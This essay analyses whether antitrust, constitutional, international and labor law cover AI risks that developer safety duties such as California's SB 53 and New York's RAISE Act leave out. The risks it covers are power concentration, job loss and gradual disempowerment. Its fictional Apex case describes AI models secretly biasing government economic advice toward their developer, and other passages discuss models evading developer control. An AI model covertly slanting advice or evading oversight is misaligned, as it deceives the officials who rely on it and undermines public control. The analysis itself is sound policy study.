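# Whether antitrust, constitutional and international law cover the AI risks that developer safety duties leave out

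## What the dispute is about

Governments that regulate advanced AI for safety mostly do it through *developer duties*, which are legal obligations on the company that builds an AI model, such as testing it, publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. These duties mostly bind *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, which legislators usually identify by computing power and revenue. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is a typical example. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. Developer duties cover a short list of catastrophes, and people disagree about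 whether other law covers the risks left out.

All but one detail of the following fictional case comes from *Extreme power concentration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In 2029 a US company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. US officials fear that China will overtake the country and put all American AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind US AI, but drops the idea when the council's economic models forecast collapse if he goes ahead. The models all run on Apex technology and bias their advice in Apex's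 favor, too subtly for weaker systems to detect. By 2035 a few executives could take over the council outright, but they don't need to because every major decision already goes their way.

Apex also obeys the safety law throughout. It publishes its framework, runs and passes every required test, and reports its incidents on time.

Apex probably did not breach the developer safety duty. According to a machine-written summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50, SB 53 is concerned with risks such as weapon creation, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Nobody at Apex built a weapon, and the models stayed under control, though the wrong people controlled them. A lawyer might argue that a hidden bias toward the developer is itself a safety incident, but that would depend on the wording of the statute. Either way, a company will not find that bias by testing whether its models help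 with pathogens.

Weapons and cyberattacks are *listed risks* under such a law, meaning risks that a developer duty explicitly covers. What happens to the government in the Apex story is an *excluded risk*, meaning a risk outside the duty's list or definition.

### Three excluded risks

*Power concentration* means that a small group gains power over others that no one can check, through a company, a government or both. Apex does it through both. 80,000 Hours also describes shorter routes, such as a military whose AI systems obey the head of state instead of the law, or AI systems secretly loyal to a few people. Either could allow a coup with very few human supporters. Researchers often use a wider category. The entry for "power centralization" in *The AI risk repository* (2024), for example, also includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used that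 entry in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an anonymous, three-round survey of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Those who rated this risk gave an 18% chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changes, and 11% if governments and companies take cost-effective measures. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms. Because the category combines seizures of power with ordinary inequality, the 18% is not an estimate of the chance that somebody captures a government. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers.

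*Labor displacement* is the loss of paid work because AI does it. Suppose that an insurer gives its claims to AI agents and stops replacing the clerks who leave, and that its competitors do the same within a year or two. No system malfunctions and no manager breaks a rule. Each firm's decision is defensible, but together the decisions cause a harm that no single firm chose. Nobody knows how far this will go. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116. The 69-year gap between these answers is a reason to doubt both.

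*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their part in them, without any single seizure of power. For example, a democratic government now depends on its citizens' work and taxes, which gives it a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and content. 80,000 Hours points out that this reason would fade if AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, even if elections continued. Nobody has to plan gradual disempowerment. It differs from power concentration because it may leave no small group in charge whom anyone could remove, although the two can easily occur together. Large-scale labor displacement would contribute to both.

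### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea that some AI harms have no culprit is older than the current statutes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts tended to sort AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, usually with malicious intent, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They thought both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on remedies aimed at one bad actor or one careless engineer. They proposed adding a *structural perspective*, which means considering how a technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they act.

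They illustrated structural risk with the European railways of 1914. The trains worked as intended, but on one prominent account of the First World War, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, and so helped to bring about a war that few had wanted. In their account, a risk is structural if changing any one agent's behavior would leave the level of risk about the same. They gave monopolistic markets and labor displacement as examples, so two of the three excluded risks already appeared in their work in some form.

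Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied the idea of structure even to harms that look like plain accidents, rather than treating it as a separate third category. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors.

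Later writers have mostly turned the perspective into a category of risk, often under another name. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), puts power concentration, mass unemployment and human enfeeblement under "systemic risks", a category alongside misuse and misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, also has a systemic category, whose two chapters cover labor markets and human autonomy. Concentration of power has no chapter of its own, although the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords names it among the report's subjects. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they point readers with broader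 concerns to other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It sets structural risks aside because they are much harder for a developer to address and often require "new norms or institutions".

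The Apex case fits this scheme badly. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, and misalignment as harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Neither definition applies if the developer wants the harm, though Shah and colleagues say that their categories are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The case is hardly structural either, since a few executives might have prevented it by acting differently. So power concentration can be the deliberate act of identifiable people, and calling it "structural" can hide that. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, commented under the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that to him the word suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. This matters for law because a court or an agency generally needs someone to proceed against.

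### The other bodies of law

Here, an *instrument* is any body of law or institution that could deal with a risk, such as a statute, constitution, treaty or agency. Three kinds recur in arguments for keeping the list of risks covered by developer safety duties short.

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids companies to fix prices or otherwise agree not to compete, or to gain or keep a monopoly by unlawful means. It also allows authorities to stop mergers that would harm competition. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce it, and state attorneys general and injured private parties can also sue. In the European Union, the European Commission and the national competition authorities enforce it. Lawyers disagree about its purpose. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in the age of AI, people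 in the New Deal era saw antitrust as a way to restrain concentrated private power, with economic efficiency only part of its purpose.

Constitutional checks limit public power roughly as competition law limits private power. A constitution divides authority among a legislature, an executive and courts, and in a federal country between the national government and the states. It also requires elections and protects rights. Judges enforce it when someone with standing brings a case, legislators through budgets, investigations and impeachment, and voters through elections. These rules mostly bind governments, so they fit poorly when a company holds the power.

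Treaties are promises between states. Each state carries out its promises through its own law, and the other parties watch for breaches by whatever means the treaty provides, such as reports, inspections or a tribunal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stressed that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose a rule that everyone grudgingly accepts, whereas no overarching legitimate authority exists between states. They were still somewhat encouraged by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and by the Montreal Protocol on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

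Antitrust, constitutional and international law have little to do with a clerk losing a job to software. For that problem, defenders of short lists of developer safety duties look to employment, tax and welfare law.

### The two positions

Defenders of a narrow developer duty base it on what a developer can do. A company can test whether its model helps someone design a pathogen, and withhold or change the model if it does, but no test before release can show whether a country will have enough jobs in ten years. Saeri and colleagues, in discussing their survey, conclude that risks rooted in market structure and the distribution of income are a matter for competition policy, labor protections and governance arrangements, and that safeguards built into a model cannot resolve them. On this view, the Apex merger was a job for the antitrust agencies and the secret council a job for Congress and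 the courts, and a longer safety statute would only have added paperwork. Even 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, grants that the default regulatory response in a country like the United States might be enough, because voters, journalists and most people who now hold power would fight to keep their power.

Critics can accept the point about testing and still object that other areas of law do not reach these risks in the form AI gives them. 80,000 Hours argues that existing checks and balances were made for a world that runs on human labor, in which no one has an overwhelming advantage in capability, and that AI could undermine them. Grey and Segerie think that traditional accountability fails when responsibility is spread over many actors. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights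 in the European Union, makes a milder criticism. It argues that the EU already has many of the legal tools it needs, including its Charter of rights, data protection law, the Digital Markets Act and competition law, but has not yet connected them.

Some critics go further and want developers to answer for the excluded risks. They can cite the survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks. The survey offers only limited support for this position and cannot settle what a statute should list, because governments and regulators got ratings just as high, the rating combined who can act, who should act and who contributes to the harm, and the survey did not cover which measures would work.

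The dispute is over whether another body of law deals with a risk just because the risk belongs to it. In the Apex story, the merger belongs to competition law, but nobody blocks it. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks aside because these often require *new* norms or institutions. That is sensible in a laboratory's research plan, which was their subject. But if they are right, existing norms and institutions often do not yet cover these risks, so a legislator who uses the same argument to defend a short list is supporting the critics' case.

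The answer may differ from one risk to the next, so a legislator, regulator or analyst has to assess each risk separately. They first find out what a given duty leaves out and weigh the reasons for leaving it out. They then apply the *coverage test*, seven questions for judging whether an instrument deals with a risk in practice, to competition law, constitutional checks, employment, tax and welfare law, and treaties. Gradual disempowerment needs separate treatment because it spans all of these areas. Any risk, or part of one, for which no existing instrument passes the test is a *coverage gap*, and the last step is to decide what to do about it.

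## How to read a safety duty for what it leaves out

SB 53 has a few express exclusions, but most of what it leaves out falls outside its definition of "catastrophic risk". The rest of the act depends on that definition, including the safety framework that a large developer publishes, the summaries it sends to the Office of Emergency Services and the special protection for employees who report dangers. A reader can find out whether the act covers a risk by checking the risk against each phrase of the definition. It helps to keep checking after finding one phrase that excludes the risk, because a legislator who wants to include it must change every such phrase.

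### The definition, phrase by phrase

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. Section 22757.11(c) defines "catastrophic risk". The definition first requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the definition includes "use", it also covers models that a company keeps for itself.

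To meet the thresholds, the conduct must contribute materially to death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be intangible, so stolen trade secrets could count. Losses of jobs, votes, privacy or political influence don't count, however many people suffer them.

Summaries are a poor guide to wording like this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) quotes the definition correctly early on but later paraphrases it as damage to "rights in money or property". That paraphrase would give a worker who loses future pay a better claim than the law does.

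The harm must also arise "from a single incident". The act defines "critical safety incident" but not "incident", so a court might have to decide whether a hundred small thefts by copies of one model in one month count as one incident or a hundred. The phrase excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents, however large the total. If a model contributes to one unconnected death a week, the 52 deaths in a year exceed the threshold, but they don't qualify because each is a separate incident.

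The incident must then involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

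The last two items describe a model acting on its own. Suppose an executive orders a model to attack a power grid and supervises it throughout. On the plain wording, the second item does not apply because a human is supervising, and the third does not apply because the model obeys. The attack would be a serious crime, but not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The act's reporting rules have a similar limit. One kind of reportable incident is a model using deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls. In the Apex story, the hidden bias favored the developer and deceived its customers, so Apex would not have had to report it on that ground.

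The express exclusions matter only after that. Two narrow ones cover information that is already public in much the same form, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A third excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", but not risks from unlawful federal activity or from the activity of states and foreign governments. Under section 5(d), the act also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

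SB 53's exclusion for equity is easy to miss because it is in a separate section, 22757.16, after the penalties. Under that section, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property, so investors' losses never count toward the $1 billion. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives a mild example of such losses. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading on November 30, 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive wrote that its model Claude was speeding up the replacement of outside software. Even if AI wiped out most of the software industry's market value, shareholders' losses would not be property damage under SB 53.

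According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exclusions for equity and for lawful federal activity were among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Because these exclusions came out of bargaining, they are not evidence that anyone had checked whether other laws cover what they remove. The wider risks, at least, were left out knowingly. The same analysis describes labor disruption, market concentration and the use of powerful systems to suppress dissent, then explains the bill's narrower scope, which is built around abilities that used to require experts.

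By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, and nothing else in the act prompts the legislature to revisit that definition.

### Three scenarios

Three invented cases show how the phrases work together.

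- **Job cuts.** A bank gives the work of a large operations campus to AI agents that run on a frontier model. It cuts 20,000 jobs, each paying $100,000 a year, at an even pace over two years. In that time the staff lose $2 billion in wages.
- **A political takeover.** The head of a frontier developer uses a model that the company has not released to plan campaigns, find pressure points on officials and run a network of loyalists, until he in effect controls the government.
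- **Surveillance.** A federal agency uses a frontier model to match phone records, camera footage and online posts for the whole population. It has legal authority for every step.

| | Harm threshold | Single incident | Listed cause | Express exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts | Fails: future wages are probably not property | Fails: two years of decisions | Fails: the agents do lawful work | None needed |
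| Political takeover | Fails: no mass injury or property loss | Fails if gradual | Fails: the model obeys a person | None applies |
| Surveillance | Fails: no mass injury or property loss | Fails: a continuing program | Fails: no weapon, crime or escape | Lawful federal activity |

All three fail to meet the harm threshold, but each would need different changes to be covered. Even if the bank dismissed everyone on one day and a court accepted that lost wages are property, the job cuts would still fall outside the act, because no model built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. To make SB 53 cover labor displacement, legislators would have to rewrite the definition almost completely.

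The takeover comes closer to being covered. If it ended in a coup that killed 200 people in a day, it would meet the harm threshold and the single-incident requirement, but it would fall outside the listed causes because the leader was supervising the model. The act would cover it if, for example, the model helped to make a nerve agent or carried out the killing with nobody supervising it.

A lawyer might also argue that the "frontier developer" is the company and not its chief, so a model working for him without the board's knowledge is evading the developer's control. But the model is still doing what its user wants, and the statute refers to evading the control of the "developer or user" without explaining what happens when the two disagree. An employee who discovered the plan would face the same uncertainty, because SB 53 protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a danger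 "resulting from a catastrophic risk" or a breach of the act. Otherwise the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

The surveillance case has already failed three tests, but the federal exclusion still matters because it would apply even if the harm were far worse. If the system wrongly identified people as armed suspects and more than 50 died in one lawful federal operation, the exclusion would apply before anyone considered the question of causes. If a state police force ran the program, the exclusion would not apply, but ordinary surveillance would still fall below the harm threshold. The word "lawful" is also hard to apply in practice, because courts can take years to rule on a surveillance program and the developer has to decide in the meantime what to assess and report.

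### State laws that follow California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now has almost the same scope as California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to deaths or serious injuries of 100 or more people, according to BillTrack50's summary. Amendments that replaced that text became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The new definition, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's figures, single-incident wording, three causes and exclusion for lawful federal activity. The law firm Morrison Foerster also concludes, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, that the two laws share one definition. New York therefore lowered its casualty threshold without adding any new kind of risk, and all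 three scenarios fall outside its definition at the same points as in California's.

The New York and California laws differ in other ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's law defines a "person" who can be a developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a government agency that trained its own model would have no duties under it. New York also exempts universities doing academic research and the state's Empire AI consortium, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, from the insurance publisher IRMI.

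From 2028, the office that runs the New York law must report each year with any "recommended updates to this article". Unlike California's Department of Technology, it could therefore propose adding excluded risks to the law's list. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois has also enacted AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* in the Indian magazine Business Today. New York closely copied California, but Illinois may not have, so an analyst should check the Illinois statute, SB 315, for the same phrases before assuming that it shares the list.

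### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk more broadly. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A company can show that it complies by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document whose chapter on safety and security sets out the procedure.

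A company that signs that chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix gives examples of what to consider, including concentration of power, democratic processes, privacy and economic security.

The Code therefore covers power concentration, but much more weakly than it covers bioweapons. The company must consider the risk and then judge whether it is systemic, using criteria such as whether it is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale. The heavier duties, such as modeling how the harm could happen and deciding how much risk is acceptable, apply only if the company judges that it is. In the takeover scenario, the leader who poses the risk also runs the company that makes this judgment. The EU's AI Office receives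 the company's safety documents and can challenge them, but this check depends on what the company writes down.

Economic security is the closest example to job loss, but a company could reasonably read it as something else. Surveillance fits under privacy and fundamental rights, but the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. So the Code gives companies at least some reason to consider two of the three scenarios in a safety assessment, while SB 53 does this for none of them.

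### Companies' own frameworks

Companies publish their own lists of risks, and SB 53 gives some of these lists legal force, because a large developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is useful because it sets out criteria as well as a list. In the version of April 2025, OpenAI gives its closest attention to a risk only if the risk meets five conditions:

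- It is plausible.
- It is measurable, meaning that tests of a model's capabilities can track it.
- It is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- It is net new, meaning that the outcome was not possible at that scale or cost before generative AI.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible remedy exists.

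Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the conditions.

The excluded risks fail different conditions. Large-scale job loss could count as severe, because "economic damage" is broader than SB 53's "property". But it fits the last condition poorly, because it builds up over years and governments can compensate people. A political takeover might well be irremediable, but no test of a model can measure the danger, because it depends on who gives the orders. A developer could test for related abilities, such as persuasion, but in the same version of the framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and left it to other policies.

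The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes harmful manipulation, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment. Like OpenAI's framework, it mainly concerns what users or models might do, and it does not cover threats from the company's own leadership.

OpenAI can change its criteria without a vote or a hearing, so anyone relying on them should check the version in force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days. That framework may not be the developer's best-known safety document. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a promise about anything else, or in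 another document, is probably not enforceable under the act.

### Federal proposals and Amodei's five principles

Congress has several proposals before it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions two of them. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives its number as H.R. 9925. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. The scope of both depends on how they define "dangerous" and "catastrophic", and those definitions are the first thing to look up. (An earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year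 preemption of state laws* (2026).)

Business Today, citing Politico, reports a fuller list in a draft that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent" danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. SB 53 does not require the danger to be imminent. The draft's stricter test is understandable because its list limits a power to stop a model, while SB 53 mostly attaches its list to plans and reports.

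The draft's treatment of other authorities matters more for excluded risks. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency or officer could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own. Depending on the final wording, a risk missing from the list could be left uncovered by other agencies as well as by the safety duty. SB 53 does the opposite by making its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws. A reader looking for exclusions should therefore check both a safety bill's definition of risk and its effect on other law.

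A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligent" AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban would not depend on a list of harms. It could prevent some of the risks that safety duties leave out as a side effect, but it would do nothing about job cuts or surveillance that today's models already make possible.

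Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own outline for legislation on November 30, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, which Mynavi News and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describe in more detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
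2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
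5. **Pacing the frontier.** The authorities could halt the training or deployment of a model that fell short of the safety and security standards for its level of capability.

The second principle lists the risks. As Stanton quotes it, testing would address "biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, as well as other key national security risks". The last item is open-ended, so a regulator could use it against a plot to seize the government, but using it against ordinary job cuts would be a stretch.

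The first and third principles might do more about a takeover than the list would. An evaluator with an employee's access could notice that the chief executive was using an unreleased model for politics, whether or not the law named that risk. SB 53 does not provide for such evaluators, and it lets a large developer send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Amodei's principles help least in the surveillance case, because the government that could block the model would also be using it.

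## How to weigh the reasons for leaving a risk out

The case for a short list of risks combines four claims:

1. A developer cannot show that its model is safe against job loss, concentrated power or gradual disempowerment.
2. A developer does not control whether these things happen.
3. Other institutions know more about them and have a better right to decide them.
4. Bills that take on too much fail, and then they protect nobody.

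Legislators can accept a reason for leaving job loss out of developer safety duties and reject the same reason for a political takeover, so they need to judge each reason separately for each risk.

Defenders sometimes offer a shorter test, but it doesn't explain why the list of risks stops where it does, so the four claims still have to. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal written mainly for the US government, lists a risk if the harm is severe, hard to reverse and something that frontier models could plausibly bring about soon. A successful coup is not on the list, though it would be severe and very hard to reverse, and Anthropic's chief executive thinks AI could make one possible before long. Permanent mass unemployment, also left out, might meet the test too.

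### Amodei's division of labor

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the fullest recent plan for dividing AI risks among different kinds of law. It proposes binding rules for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold, and the government could block a release only because of those four risks, with protections against political favoritism. Amodei compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

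He proposes separate policies for everything else:

- **Jobs.** Governments would collect better data on displacement and pay for wage insurance, which tops up the income of people who have to take a lower-paid job. Employers would get tax incentives to avoid layoffs. If demand for labor fell permanently, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for long-term income support.
- **State power.** Fully autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts, legislation and senior officers, and the government could not use them at home. It could no longer get around privacy law by buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's.
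- **Company power.** AI companies would divide power internally more than ordinary companies do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission.
- **Geopolitics.** A coalition of democracies would share chips, keep them from adversaries, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression.

Company power fits badly into Amodei's plan. He mostly refers back to his safety rules to address it, but the government could use its blocking power only against the four listed risks, and a company with unchecked power is not one of them. His proposals do not include competition law.

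The plan does not address gradual disempowerment. The closest he comes is discussing people's need for "meaning, purpose, and agency", which he considers more important than income. He thinks society has to work this out together, and that policy cannot address it directly but can give society more time.

### What a developer can show

Amodei's comparison with aircraft is the best argument for the claim about proof. An aviation authority can test whether a wing will hold, but no test could settle whether a new airliner will ruin a railway town, so nobody asks the manufacturer to prove that it won't. A duty to prove it would either ground every new aircraft or produce worthless paperwork. A duty to prove that a model won't cause unemployment would likewise either block every new model or produce worthless paperwork.

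If developers cannot prove that a system is safe, that is a reason not to require proof. A law can still make a company report what it knows, keep records, restrict access to a system or let inspectors in, without requiring it to predict the outcome. Banks have to report suspicious transfers, although no bank could prove that its accounts are free of money laundering. Anyone who concludes that developers should have no duty at all must also show that proof is the only useful thing a developer could provide.

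Anthropic wants safety tests for only four risks, and harm to jobs isn't one of them, but it still wants developers to have a duty concerning jobs. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which came out with Amodei's essay, asks for rules requiring AI laboratories, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers.

Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers of AI would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. The aim was to give legislators evidence for writing more precise rules later. By the same reasoning, legislators could begin with disclosure for the excluded risks, which they understand about as poorly now as they understood the listed ones then.

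A developer can't fully prove safety against the listed risks either. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that no model is safe in itself, because its safety depends on the systems around it and on continuous monitoring. If the list included only risks that a company could prove it had dealt with, it might be empty.

The claim justifies leaving labor displacement out of a testing duty but not out of a reporting duty, because developers can see which tasks customers hand over to AI and statistics offices mostly can't.

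For power concentration, the claim is only partly true. A company cannot prove that nobody will use its models to seize power, but it can show an inspector which people have access to its unreleased models and whether it logs every use.

The argument for leaving out a risk because it is hard to measure is strongest for gradual disempowerment, since nobody has agreed on what to measure. Figures on how much government work AI models do would help, but a statute would first have to define what to count.

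### What a developer controls

A developer that sells claims software to insurers does not decide whether they stop replacing their claims clerks. Holding back on its own would not help much either, because the insurers could buy from someone else. Anthropic makes this point, but it would still support government rules and incentives for individual firms to slow displacement if disruption outran the economy's ability to adapt, which it associates with unemployment of around 10%. Its condition is that these measures apply to the whole field, and the firms could be employers as well as developers. A single firm's lack of control is a reason not to blame that firm, but it also supports a rule that binds all of them.

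Developers don't control terrorists, yet safety laws still cover help with biological weapons. A developer can block weapons-related uses and keep the rest of the product, for example by refusing questions about nerve agents while still selling the model to chemists. It can't do this for job loss, because the work an insurer pays the model to do is the same work that displaces its clerks. The developer could only sell less, or sell more slowly. So lack of control is a good reason to keep labor displacement out of any duty to *prevent* harm.

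It is a poor reason to leave out power concentration when the person gaining power runs the developer. Here the work of Ball and Ramakrishnan is useful, because they would change what the law regulates. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published, distinguishes three approaches:

- *Model-based regulation* applies to models with certain properties, usually the amount of computing power that went into training them.
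- *Use-based regulation* applies to what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants.
- *Entity-based regulation* applies to the company, and covers its activities as a whole.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think models are a poor target for regulation because the technology changes too quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power to be covered by that year's California bill. They also criticize use-based rules for spreading the burden too widely. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

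They would instead regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The duties could range from regular disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. They don't choose a level of oversight, but they say some real transparency seems prudent. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

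Some of the dangers proposed for coverage have nothing to do with a model's properties. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff, or secretly abolish an internal body that was supposed to restrain it. A developer might also use its own model to make money on the financial markets.

An entity-based law could cover the takeover scenario, which SB 53 misses because the model obeys the company's head. A duty to disclose risky internal uses and changes in governance could expose his plan whether or not the model obeyed him. Ball and Ramakrishnan had cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive models in mind, so applying their proposal to a takeover extends it. They also admit that it may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread to companies below the threshold.

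An entity-based law would do less about the other cases. It would not bind the federal agency, and it would bind the bank only if the bank also built frontier models. But developers have some influence even over a state's abuse of AI. For example, Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, which only the people who train a system can do. He lists the proposal under civil liberties, but in practice it would be a developer duty.

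No single developer has much control over gradual disempowerment. Developers as a group choose whether to design products that help people do their work or replace them, but customers and competitors strongly influence that choice.

### Who should decide

The strongest argument for leaving labor displacement out of developers' safety duties concerns competence and legitimacy. If the law made developers responsible for unemployment, they would have to decide which occupations their models could take over and how fast, and the affected accountants and translators would have no vote. People elect legislatures to settle taxes, benefits and the pace of economic change. An office that employs virologists and security engineers to read safety reports has no special knowledge of wage insurance.

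The case for leaving out power concentration depends on who is gaining the power. If a company is, the government has an obvious right to step in. If the head of state is, the institution with the right to act may be the one people need protection from. The Decoder's news article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that the essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he thinks existing legal and constitutional protections are not fully equipped for the danger. Courts and legislators also need to know what an agency is doing with AI before they can stop it, and sometimes only the developer will be able to tell them.

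For gradual disempowerment, it is hard to say which institution the claim refers to. No agency has the job of preventing it.

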